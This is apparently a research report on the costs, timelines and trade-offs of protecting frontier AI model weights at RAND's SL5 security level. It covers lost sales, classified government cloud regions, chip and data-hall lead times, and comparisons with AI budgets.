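Keeping the strongest model internal fits the draft standard best, but it could reduce sales. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from customers, and $6 billion of that depends on offering its strongest model. Withholding the model would cost up to $6 billion a year in sales, more than five times the one-off premium estimated earlier for a secure 300-megawatt hall. A six-month delay would cost up to $3 billion. Profit would fall by less because the developer could use the freed computers for something else.

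Withdrawing a model after release may do more damage than never releasing it, because customers will have built products on it. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the security firm Secure ISS warned Australian businesses about "building on borrowed ground". A developer that plans to switch SL5 on within six months is planning for a similar withdrawal, so its contracts should allow for one.

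Serving a weaker model preserves more of the revenue, but the model must run on a separate network because customers can't reach any part of the SL5 network, even outside the weight enclave. Moving a 200-gigabyte model out of an isolated network would take four months under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month. The developer could instead train the weaker model outside on text from the stronger one, and could export about 12.5 billion tokens of that text a month under the same limit. Better training text would make the weaker model more useful, but also more valuable to a thief.

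Approved customers might pay for isolation. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) reports that air-gapped servers have become vital to some large AI users. But these users want to protect their own data, and a server on their premises would take the weights out of the developer's building. A sealed device could satisfy both sides, but ordinary hardware would force one to trust the other. US agencies also have an alternative. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Palantir offers them NVIDIA's open models on isolated systems and lets them keep the weights of the versions they train. A closed model would have to be good enough to make up for giving them less control.

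A short customer list doesn't guarantee security, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a contractor's access showed. A developer therefore has to vet its customers' systems and staff as well as its own, which limits how quickly it can add customers.

The fourth choice, a lower security level for public products, keeps almost all the revenue but works only for models whose theft the developer is willing to risk. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even if every other copy is comprehensively protected. A developer that ran the same model at SL5 internally and SL3 publicly would therefore bear the high cost of SL5 without protecting the weights to that level. Public systems also need faster repairs than they used to, because *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from the discovery of a flaw to a confirmed exploit at 10 hours, down from 9.7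 months in 2022.

Another advantage of separate public sites is that they can open on an ordinary construction schedule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, used a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Scaling that up to 300 megawatts gives $1.5 billion, which is more than the estimated $1.12 billion premium for the secure building. A developer should therefore not make its whole commercial expansion wait for SL5 chips or shielding.

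### When internal research is worth more than sales

Thiergart and colleagues argue that these losses will matter less as AI companies approach full automation of their own research. At that stage, they expect the economic value of the best models to come increasingly from internal research rather than from customers. An isolated model can still do that research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be one or two years from autonomously building its successor. Both support the forecast of automation, but neither compares the value of research with that of sales.

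Isolation also slows research, and that loss grows with the research's value. Let customer profit from the strongest model equal 1 and the value of its internal research equal *V*. If isolation removes all the customer profit and a share *s* of the research value, the fraction of total value lost is (1 + *sV*)/(1 + *V*). The table sets *s* to 9 and 29 per cent, two of the slowdowns from the earlier model of research speed. This assumes that research loses value in proportion to its speed.

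| Research value compared with customer profit | Loss with no slowdown | Loss with 9% slowdown | Loss with 29% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 4 times as large | 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 19 times as large | 5% | 14% | 33% |

Isolation takes a smaller share of the total as research becomes more valuable, but with a 29 per cent slowdown that share never falls below 29 per cent. The dollar loss doesn't shrink unless sales fall for some other reason. A developer that gives up sales also needs investors or other products to fund its computers until its research pays off.

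An isolated model could still earn money if the company sold its discoveries instead of access to it. At $25 per million tokens, ordinary answers bring in about $6,250 per gigabyte. A design for a new drug might fit in a megabyte and be worth millions of dollars, so the output limit would hardly affect such sales. The revenue would take longer to arrive, because someone would still have to test the drug.

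A company can estimate *V* from how it already divides its computers between customers and research. If it turns away paying customers to keep capacity for its own researchers, it values that research at least as much as the profit those customers would have brought. A company that gives customers priority whenever capacity is short has not yet reached the stage that Thiergart and colleagues describe, and should budget for the lost sales in full.

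## Using classified government cloud regions

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already run isolated clouds for US agencies that handle classified information. The buildings are finished, the staff hold clearances and the government has approved the systems, so a developer that moved its models into one of these clouds might avoid years of construction. So far, companies have mainly used them to offer finished models to government users, which takes much less computing power than training new ones.

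### Who runs the regions and how they are isolated

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider manages as one location. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its first region for unclassified government work in 2011, its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, according to Amazon. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) reported that AWS had two Secret and two Top Secret regions by June 2025. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists three Secret regions more than 500 miles apart, and the company opened a Top Secret cloud in August 2021. These clouds have their own data centres, their own fibre and a staff of US citizens, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2021). Google and Oracle also sell isolated clouds for classified work.

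The US Defense Department sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks, sets out the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The provider must dedicate the whole installation to government work, including the systems its administrators use, and house it in a building approved for classified information. Users connect through SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or other approved private circuits. Agencies may share a server if software keeps their work apart, but they can't share one with the provider's ordinary commercial customers.

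An Impact Level 6 cloud runs on separate hardware, but DISA expects its design to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. This spares the provider from maintaining a second product, but it also lets an attacker search the public version for flaws that the classified one may share.

The people who operate such a cloud must be US citizens with a suitable clearance, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*. They must also have passed a Single Scope Background Investigation, the type traditionally required for Top Secret access.

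DISA's guide covers nothing above Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "Impact Level 7" as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud has authorisation under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' directive on approving computer systems, and runs in buildings accredited to ICD 705.

### How a system gets authority to operate

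Approval at Impact Level 6 takes two steps. DISA first assesses the cloud service against FedRAMP High, the strictest federal rules for unclassified cloud services, plus extra military and classified requirements. If the service passes, DISA grants a provisional authorisation. An agency that wants to use the service then assesses the system it plans to run there, and one of its officials decides whether to accept the remaining risk and grant an authority to operate.

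A developer that sold its model as a service on AWS would inherit Amazon's approval for the buildings and hardware, but its own software would need a separate authorisation. Each authorisation covers only one service, and DISA can revoke it.

Even the inherited part can save a lot of time, because a new tenant doesn't have to wait for the buildings to be accredited. Microsoft had finished building its Top Secret regions by 7 December 2020 but was still working on accreditation, according to *Microsoft launches Azure Government Top Secret cloud to handle classified data*. The authorised service opened eight months later, even though Microsoft already had experience running a Secret cloud.

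### Who may become a customer

A developer can't simply rent space in these regions to protect its own research. DISA limits Impact Level 6 to federal agencies and contractors that operate a Secret system for the Defense Department. Contractors may use it mainly to fulfil their contract, but they can get approval to store and process other Secret defence information there. The weights of a commercial model are not classified, so a developer's ordinary research fits neither purpose.

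In 2026 Amazon opened its Secret region to more of the contractors' own work through Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets cleared contractors and research institutions run classified workloads that they own. Northrop Grumman was the first to use it. Amazon says it can set up a new environment in days, while buying hardware and preparing a facility typically takes months. But a customer must first belong to the National Industrial Security Program, the government's scheme for supervising cleared contractors. It also needs approval from DCSA and a secure facility of its own to connect from. A developer without classified contracts would meet none of these requirements.

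The government could remove the eligibility problem by classifying the weights, but this would create larger ones. Everyone who worked directly with the weights would need a clearance, which would exclude most of the developer's foreign researchers. The company would also have to remove the model from its commercial servers. A more realistic arrangement is for the developer to supply a model to an agency under contract, as in the published deployments of frontier models.

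### Frontier models on classified networks

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). About 10,000 people could in theory use the service. The model was static, meaning it could read users' files but not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not turn up in another's answers. The 18 months did not include testing and accreditation by the agencies, which still had to happen after the service went live.

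OpenAI instead supplied its weights to a government laboratory. On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would run OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer it had installed the year before. OpenAI said the deal covered "o1 or another o-series model", so the partners could choose a newer model later. In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to a Vox report by Joshua Keating, quoted in a forum post by Teun van der Weij. Scientists used the model for general research until August, when the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research, which cut off several other research projects. By 28 August o3 was running on the classified network, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported.

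Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified users, in June 2025. The military also used Claude on classified networks through Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. That arrangement broke down in early 2026 because Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company is challenging in court.

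On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI from SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle at Impact Levels 6 and 7. DefenseScoop (2026) described the agreements as signed, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising the details. The announcements gave no launch dates or prices, so planners can learn little from these deals about cost or timing. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticised the department for releasing no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse.

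Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by 10 September the military had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others, and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

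| Deployment | Time taken | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies, May 2024 | 18 months | Design work and overhauling an existing supercomputer, but not final accreditation |
| o3 on Venado, August 2025 | 7 months | From the announcement to classified use, including about three months of general research |
| Replacing Claude on the military's classified systems, September 2026 | Just over 6 months for 90 per cent | Moving work to other models after the dispute came to a head in late February |

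These jobs were too different for their times to show that classified deployment is steadily getting faster. Microsoft had to work out how to isolate a large language model, while the laboratory already had a suitable computer and the military was replacing one supplier with others. Still, the times suggest that six months is not unusually slow, even when the computers already exist.

### How much computing power is available

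Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each with one GPU. The illustrative 300-megawatt site used in earlier sections has 180,000 newer GPUs in 2,500 racks, and about 36 of those racks would hold as many GPUs as Venado has. Venado can run a finished model for a limited group of scientists, but it is far too small to train the next one. A training run that kept 100,000 similar chips busy for three months would take Venado almost ten years.

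In November 2025 Amazon announced a much larger plan to invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government customers. Construction would start in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for AI and other supercomputing work across AWS's Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions. Amazon did not announce how it would divide the capacity. If each of the three levels got an equal share, the two classified levels would together receive about 870 megawatts, shared among all their government customers.

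A single commercial AI site can be as large as Amazon's entire planned expansion. The Stargate project's campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned at about 1.2 gigawatts, and OpenAI and its partners set a goal of 10 gigawatts for the whole project. A developer with its own large site could therefore have more computing power than all the agencies sharing Amazon's expansion combined.

Amazon's figures come to about $38 billion per gigawatt, while the illustrative site would cost $40 billion per gigawatt before any security premium. This suggests, though only weakly, that classified capacity need not cost much more than ordinary capacity. Amazon's "up to $50 billion" is a ceiling, the unclassified share is unknown, and Amazon may count different items.

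Little public evidence shows how far construction has progressed. Amazon's main announcements for government customers in 2026 concerned existing services. According to Amazon, they included Secret Cloud for Industry, with up to $20 million in credits for defence companies, and a $1 billion framework of credits to help intelligence agencies move to AWS. These credits make the regions cheaper to use but do not add chips to them.

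### Whether this route is faster

Whether a classified region saves time depends on what the developer wants to do there:

| Purpose | Likely to save time? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a finished model to government agencies | Yes | Separate approval for the developer's service |
| Give a small internal team a protected place to study one model | Possibly | Qualifying as a customer and getting the team cleared |
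| Train the next frontier model | Not at present | Too little computing power |

Training would mostly lose the advantage of existing buildings, because the provider would have to build new data centres for the extra capacity. The developer would therefore face the usual delays for power, chips and construction, though it could still benefit from the provider's experience with accreditation. It would need to reserve capacity before the provider settled the design, and compete with agencies for it.

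Clearances are another obstacle, because the provider's cleared staff can run the buildings and servers but can't do the developer's research. The developer's own researchers would need clearances, which would take months even for a small team, and non-citizens normally couldn't take part. A developer might be able to clear 50 people to study one dangerous model, but it could hardly move its whole research department into a classified region.

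Updates also take longer to reach users. OpenAI released GPT-4 publicly in March 2023, almost 14 months before Microsoft's isolated version went live. For o3, the delay between public release and use on a classified network was about four months, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5. If a developer released a model every three months and each took four months to reach the classified region, users there would always be one or two releases behind. A model trained inside the region would not have this delay, but for now computing power limits training there.

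Older tools can slow people down as much as older models can. An American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. GenAI.mil, the military's platform for commercial AI models, gave the official no way to build agents or connect a model to an email inbox. This is one person's impression of an unclassified system, so it isn't a basis for estimating productivity in a Secret region, but it does show that people need more than access to a strong model. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that even for this unclassified platform, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product only after months of security testing.

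A developer that relied on classified regions would also depend heavily on its relationship with the government. Anthropic's models were widely used on classified networks, but it lost most of that work within months over contract terms governing how the military could use the models. The dispute was not about whether Anthropic could store its own weights in a government region. Still, a developer whose only protected site was in such a region would need to know where its weights and staff could go if the contract ended.

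### Copies in a commercial cloud

Most of these deployments do little to protect the developer's weights, because a thief can attack the same or a closely related model on commercial servers. Suppose the commercial copy has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen in a year and the classified copy has a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is 10.9 per cent, slightly higher than it would be without the classified copy. The chance falls to 1 per cent only if the developer keeps no copy outside the classified region.

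Agencies isolate these models to keep the secret documents they put into them from leaking, rather than to protect the weights. Isolation can achieve this even if a foreign state has already stolen the weights. Microsoft's 18 months are therefore useful evidence of how long it takes to move a model behind an air gap, but not of how long it takes to secure a developer's weights.

A classified government region would protect a model that the developer had never put on its commercial systems. For example, the developer could train a version inside the region and keep it there. If that version began as a commercial model, a thief could still steal the original, but not the improvements made inside the region.

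### Whether Top Secret accreditation amounts to SL5

Top Secret accreditation would meet much of SL5 but not all of it. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material, along with strict limits on outgoing data and eight independent layers of defence. Similarly, Impact Level 6 includes the FedRAMP High rules that RAND used as its external standard for SL4, but a system can follow those rules without meeting the other SL4 requirements.

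Thiergart and colleagues also treat government rules as a starting point, expecting SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well as new ones for AI. They plan to publish a detailed comparison of Impact Level 6 and SL5 in a later version. They suggest that even ICD 705 may need additional rules for AI data centres.

The largest gap between classified cloud regions and SL5 is probably the amount of data that can leave. Agencies want fast connections to their classified clouds, and AWS offers dedicated high-bandwidth links to its Secret regions. At 10 gigabits a second, someone could copy a two-terabyte model over such a link in about 27 minutes, compared with 40 months under RAND's SL5 limit. The copy would arrive at another approved site rather than on the open internet, so an outside thief would still have to get it out of there. That would be much easier for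 an insider at the site. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, took a large number of Top Secret files from the National Security Agency.

The chips are a further weakness. Amazon plans to equip its new government data centres with its own Trainium chips and NVIDIA hardware. Accreditation helps keep unauthorised people out of the building, but it does not add the hardware protections that commercial AI chips still lack.

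In other respects a Top Secret region is stronger than a private site built to the draft SL5 standard, because its staff hold government clearances and its accreditors can use classified information about threats and emissions. A developer that wants SL5 in such a region should therefore keep the government's vetting and buildings, and negotiate with the provider for a hardware limit on outgoing data and for accelerators that hide the weights from the provider's administrators.

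## Deciding what to start first

Whether a developer builds its own SL5 site or adapts a government region, the tasks take anywhere from days to years. The developer can postpone most of the expensive and disruptive tasks, but it has to start the slowest ones long before it knows whether it will need them.

### Paying for the option

A developer with SL5 optionality, the ability to switch SL5 on within months, would have a shielded hall, suitable chips and vetted staff, but its researchers could still use ordinary tools and its customers could reach its models online. Its research would slow and it would lose sales only once it switched SL5 on. Nevo therefore argues that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

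The option still costs money. Leaving the machines idle at the illustrative 300-megawatt site would waste $150 million a month, so the owner will want to run ordinary work in the hall before activation. But if unvetted people handle the machines during that work, the owner may have to inspect them again, and the sample inspection described earlier would take almost eight months, longer than the activation period. The owner should therefore enforce the rules on guards, escorts and vetting from the first delivery, and postpone only the network isolation and the stricter research rules. It would also need a reliable way to wipe the machines' software before activation.

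An activation period of six months also forces the company to decide early. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer set the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5. A company that releases a model every three months would have to decide two models ahead, based on a forecast of that model's capabilities.

### The draft standard as a plan

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the SL5 Task Force brings the interested parties together, maps how an attacker could get in, compares today's best security with SL5, and then builds prototypes to fill the gaps. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the task force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

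The March 2026 draft standard came out of nine months of workshops and research. About 100 specialists took part on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. A separate group of executives advised on strategy. The named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former National Security Agency cybersecurity director, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that being listed does not mean endorsement. Chips may take longer than anything else, so it matters that the unfinished list has nobody from a large maker of AI chips, although Thiergart and colleagues write that chip providers were in the executive group.

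The draft has 43 controls in ten families. Each control adds SL5 requirements to an entry in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change. Fourteen of the controls concern purchasing and suppliers. The 43 controls don't include the rules for constructing buildings, because the catalogue has no equivalent for them.

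The draft does not cover controls that a company can add quickly or defences aimed specifically at misaligned models, which it leaves for future versions. Thiergart and colleagues also have not settled several numbers that engineers need. For example, they require racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, but ask whether a lower figure would do. A designer could prepare for either answer by leaving room for the heavier racks that 100 decibels would require.

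The SL5 draft doesn't include durations, prices or an order of work, so a developer must supply all three. The official rules may also change while the developer is building. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for SL3. NIST's own analysis of AI data centre security was still an initial public draft in August, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal alert from the law firm Wiley.

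### Sorting the tasks

What matters most for the order of work is whether extra people would help:

| Kind of task | Examples | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and serial: each step waits for the one before | Chips with new security features; a new data hall | Start at once |
| Slow but parallel: many people can work side by side | Vetting staff, checking suppliers, verifying software | Finish before the new cluster needs them |
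| Quick once prepared | Imposing access rules, moving the weights, disconnecting networks | Rehearse early; carry out after the decision to activate |

A company with enough investigators can investigate 500 employees at the same time, but chip manufacturing has to wait until the design is finished, however many engineers the company employs. Data halls similarly have to wait for power, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the time it takes to get electricity matters most to a project's competitiveness.

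The quick tasks take longer if the company hasn't prepared for them. Unplugging a network cable takes seconds, but a training system may then stop working because it relied on an outside server to check a software licence or download a package. Disconnecting a small cluster for a week would expose many of these dependencies. Thiergart wants developers to make their systems radically simpler, which would also leave fewer dependencies to find.

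Installing chips is slow. In a survey by the research firm Futurum (2026), about 62 per cent of buyers took four months or more from buying a new AI cluster to its first production output, and 23 per cent took at least six. These were ordinary clusters, presumably without shielded racks or two-person rules. A developer that waits for the activation decision before buying its cluster could use up the whole six months on installation.

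### Starting SL5 before finishing SL3

RAND generally advises companies to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before spending heavily on the next. But if a company has to reach several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to identify the advanced measures that it can't complete quickly and start them while it finishes the lower levels.

Frontier developers appear to be in this position. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report put state attackers with new zero-day methods outside the scope of its current safeguards.

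Negotiating with chip makers and designing a hall mostly occupy different people from those who repair today's systems, so the two programmes only partly compete for staff. Where both need the same security engineers, the lower levels deserve priority because each completed SL3 measure helps immediately, whereas the hall protects nothing until it is finished.

### An illustrative timetable

Suppose a developer wants to be ready to activate SL5 by 1 January 2031. The durations below are assumptions, broadly in line with the lead times in earlier sections. The last column gives the latest month each task can start if nothing goes wrong.

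| Task | Months | Must wait for | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree security requirements with the chip maker | 6 | Nothing | July 2027 |
| Design the chip, up to tape-out | 18 | Chip requirements | January 2028 |
| Manufacture and deliver the chips | 12 | Chip design and supplier checks | July 2029 |
| Choose a site and design the hall | 6 | Nothing | January 2028 |
| Build and approve the hall | 24 | Hall design | July 2028 |
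| Check suppliers | 12 | Nothing | July 2028 |
| Write and verify software for the weight enclave | 18 | Chip requirements | January 2029 |
| Set up vetting and vet the staff | 12 | Nothing | July 2029 |
| Install and test the cluster | 6 | Everything above | July 2030 |

The four chip and installation tasks form the critical path, which takes 42 months (6 + 18 + 12 + 6). If the company then decided to activate at once, SL5 would be in force by July 2031.

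A one-year delay in the hardware would push readiness back a year, to January 2032. The same delay in building the hall would push it back only six months, because the hall's schedule has six months of slack. A one-year delay in vetting would not affect the readiness date if vetting had started at the beginning.

July 2027 is therefore the latest possible start, but it leaves no margin for delay. To absorb a one-year hardware delay and still meet the deadline, the developer would have had to start by July 2026. Starting in January 2027 leaves six months of margin. To be ready by the end of 2029, the latest date in the Task Force's target, the developer would have had to start by July 2026 even with no margin.

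A developer could recover time by using chips already on the market and restricting them to verified programs. If those chips arrived within a year, the hall would become the slowest part, and the total would fall to 36 months. A developer starting in January 2027 could then be ready at the end of 2029. But the chips would lack full tamper protection, so the developer would have to rely more on guards and locked racks, and its claim to SL5 would be weaker.

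The timetable also needs to include prototypes, such as the small pilot sites that Nevo proposes. The hall has six months of slack, so six months of testing before its design begins would use all of it but not delay the whole project. Twelve months of testing would delay the project by six months, unless the company designed the hall during the tests.

Even a realistic schedule can fail because five separate strands of work must all finish on time: chips, hall, suppliers, software and staff. If each had an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time and the risks were independent, the chance that all five would do so would be 33 per cent.

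### What AI labour could shorten

AI can do much of the reading, writing and calculating. It can write code and proofs, compare supplier documents, draft security plans and help engineers test a chip design. It can sort records for vetting, but investigators still have to wait for referees to answer and for people to make the final decisions.

AI speeds up physical work much less. An AI system can plan a construction site, but it can't make concrete set sooner or install a transformer that the factory hasn't delivered. A chip still has to go through its manufacturing steps one after another. Negotiations may not speed up much either, because a chip maker has to weigh one customer's request against those of its other customers.

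The timetable shows roughly how much time AI could save. If AI halved the time for chip requirements, chip design, hall design and software, the chips would arrive after 24 months and the hall would be ready after 27, cutting the total from 42 months to 33. Even if AI did all of that work instantly, building the hall and installing the cluster would still take 30 months.

### The case for waiting

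AI Lab Watch, a blog on AI companies' safety practices, predicts that AI will dramatically speed up some kinds of security work before SL5 becomes necessary. A company that pays people to do that work now may pay more than it would later. Verifying 100,000 lines of code would cost about $46 million at the rate used earlier, but about $15 million if AI reduced the labour as much as in the seL4 example. A company that waits will also know more about the final standard, and may find that it doesn't need SL5.

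For software, this argument is fairly strong. If AI cut development of the enclave software from 18 months to six, the developer could start it in January 2030 instead of January 2029 without delaying anything. But the speedup may arrive late. Nevo expects attackers to use new AI tools sooner than defenders, who often have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate their use across critical systems.

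The argument fails for chips and buildings, because they will still take years to manufacture and construct when AI labour is cheap. AI Lab Watch says that getting from an ordinary start to SL5 in less than a couple of years is probably prohibitively expensive, though this is an impression from conversations with security specialists. Relying on a future model to do the work is also risky, because a model good enough to build most of its own defences would be an obvious target for theft. If the company started the hall only once it had such a model, the model would be without SL5 for at least 30 months on the illustrative timetable.

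Starting early also costs relatively little, because the first steps on the critical path are mostly discussion and design. Twenty engineers working on chip requirements for six months would cost $5 million at $500,000 a year each. The company could still cancel before paying for construction or committing to buy chips, although a chip maker might want a purchase commitment before adding features for one customer.

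AI Lab Watch suggests that companies focus for now on work that AI won't speed up much and work that will let AI do more later. For example, an exact specification for the enclave software would let a future model write the code and prove that it meets the specification.

### Signs that a plan is failing

A programme like this can fall years behind while its monthly reports still look good. These are some of the warning signs:

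- The company orders chips before it has fixed their security requirements. Scarcity makes this tempting. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, renting NVIDIA's H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, although computing power usually gets cheaper. But a buyer that left the security features out of the contract may have no right to reject chips that lack them.
- Builders are about to close up the walls, and the engineers still disagree about shielding.
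- Managers measure progress by counting controls. A company that had met 41 of the 43 could report 95 per cent completion while the missing two, such as tamper protection and memory that the host can't read, were still years away. It might not have a hall either, since the count leaves out the construction rules.
- The chip delivery date has slipped but the readiness date hasn't moved. Either the plan had spare time in it or nobody has updated it.
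- More people and programs need direct access to the weights each quarter, so the company would have more to vet, rewrite or cut off on activation.
- Nobody has rehearsed activation, or nobody knows who has the authority to order it. The six-month figure is then only a hope, and the company may first test it after a theft.

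## Comparing the cost with frontier AI budgets

A $4 billion security programme is very expensive compared with one training run, but modest compared with a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power. A large developer in late 2026 could probably afford the buildings and hardware. Slower research can easily cost more than these, and the amount depends on how much a month's lead over competitors is worth.

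### What frontier developers spend

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. RAND cited a cost of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model. If costs kept growing at that rate, the largest runs would cost about $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, since developers rarely publish what a run costs.

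The final training run is also only part of the research bill. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of models it released. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026), illustrates a proposed form of disclosure with a hypothetical company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent for serving customers.

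The data centres cost far more than a run. The illustrative site in earlier sections works out at about $40 billion per gigawatt, roughly in line with Amazon's plan for government regions. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, though this includes warehouses as well as data centres. Specialist AI developers can now raise money on a similar scale. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record.

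The examples below use an imaginary developer with three one-gigawatt sites. It earns $50 billion a year and spends $60 billion, with the cost of its data centres spread over five years. The results depend heavily on these numbers, so a real developer should replace them with its own.

### Why one training run is the wrong yardstick

A $40 billion one-gigawatt site costs $8 billion a year when spread over five years, and electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.5 billion a year. A training run that used the whole site for three months would therefore cost about $2.1 billion, and a $4 billion security premium would be almost twice that.

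The shielding remains useful after a training run ends, so comparing its full cost with that of a single run overstates the burden. Over five years the site has room for 20 such runs, or the equivalent in experiments and serving customers. Each run should therefore bear about $200 million of the premium, which is 9 per cent of the run's cost.

The comparison does make sense for costs that recur with every run. If encryption slows training by 12 per cent, each run permanently loses that much computing power.

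### A one-gigawatt site at three levels of premium

The table separates the developer's one-off costs from its annual costs. All the percentages are assumptions. The middle column uses the earlier estimates for the 300-megawatt site, where the secure hall added 9 per cent to the total cost, and the test in which protection reduced training output by 12 per cent. The low column assumes that shielding gets much cheaper at scale and that well-tuned software keeps the loss of output to 3 per cent. The high column allows for shielded racks, more expensive chips and heavy encrypted traffic between servers.

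| Security cost of a $40 billion site | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off capital | $1.2 billion (3%) | $4 billion (10%) | $10 billion (25%) |
| Lost computing power, per year | $0.18 billion (3%) | $0.72 billion (12%) | $1.5 billion (25%) |
| Staff, guards, testing and inspections, per year | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Capital spread over five years, per year | $0.24 billion | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |
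| Total per year | $0.52 billion | $1.72 billion | $4 billion |
| Addition to the site's ordinary yearly cost | 6% | 20% | 47% |

Running costs make up at least half of the yearly total in every column, and most of that is lost computing power. A budget that covered only construction would leave these costs out. The table somewhat overstates the cost of the building work, because a shielded hall should outlast the first set of chips. The table also leaves out interest.

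Securing all three of its sites would cost the developer $1.6 billion, $5.2 billion or $12 billion a year under the low, middle and high estimates, which is 3, 9 or 20 per cent of its spending. It could pay less by securing only the machines that do research. If it divided its capacity as in Larsen and Dean's example, those machines would make up 64 per cent of the total, and the middle estimate would fall to $3.3 billion. This would work only if the customer-facing machines never held the weights that the developer is trying to protect.

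### Testing the two published totals

Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale, government-owned facilities is plausible if it includes the chips. At the middle premium, a secure one-gigawatt site costs $44 billion, so $20 billion would pay for about 450 megawatts and $30 billion for about 680. If the figure covered only the extra cost of security, $30 billion would be enough for 7.5 gigawatts, far more than a first national facility would need.

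A single large company could now pay $30 billion for such a facility, though no AI company could have in the past. The sum is 15 per cent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, or 37 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its November flotation. But a company that spent more than a third of its flotation proceeds on one secure site would have to give up a lot of ordinary capacity.

Ladish's guess that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget is less plausible at this scale. A third of the imaginary developer's spending is $20 billion a year, or $6.7 billion for each gigawatt. Security would then add 78 per cent to the ordinary cost of each site, well above the high estimate. Ladish made the guess in early 2024, when AI budgets were much smaller and a company would have had to spread the cost of inventing the missing technology over far less revenue.

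Ladish's guess looks more plausible if lost sales count as a cost. An earlier example assumed that 30 per cent of a developer's revenue depended on offering its strongest model. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would therefore lose up to $15 billion a year in sales by moving that model behind an air gap. Adding $5.2 billion for the three sites brings the total to as much as $20.2 billion, or about a third of the budget. Lost sales aren't spending, and profit would fall by less than sales, but a burden as large as Ladish's would have to come mostly from losing customers the company could no longer serve.

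### What a month's lead is worth

The cost of a delay is the number of months lost, which is fairly easy to estimate, times the value of a month's lead, which is mostly a matter of judgement.

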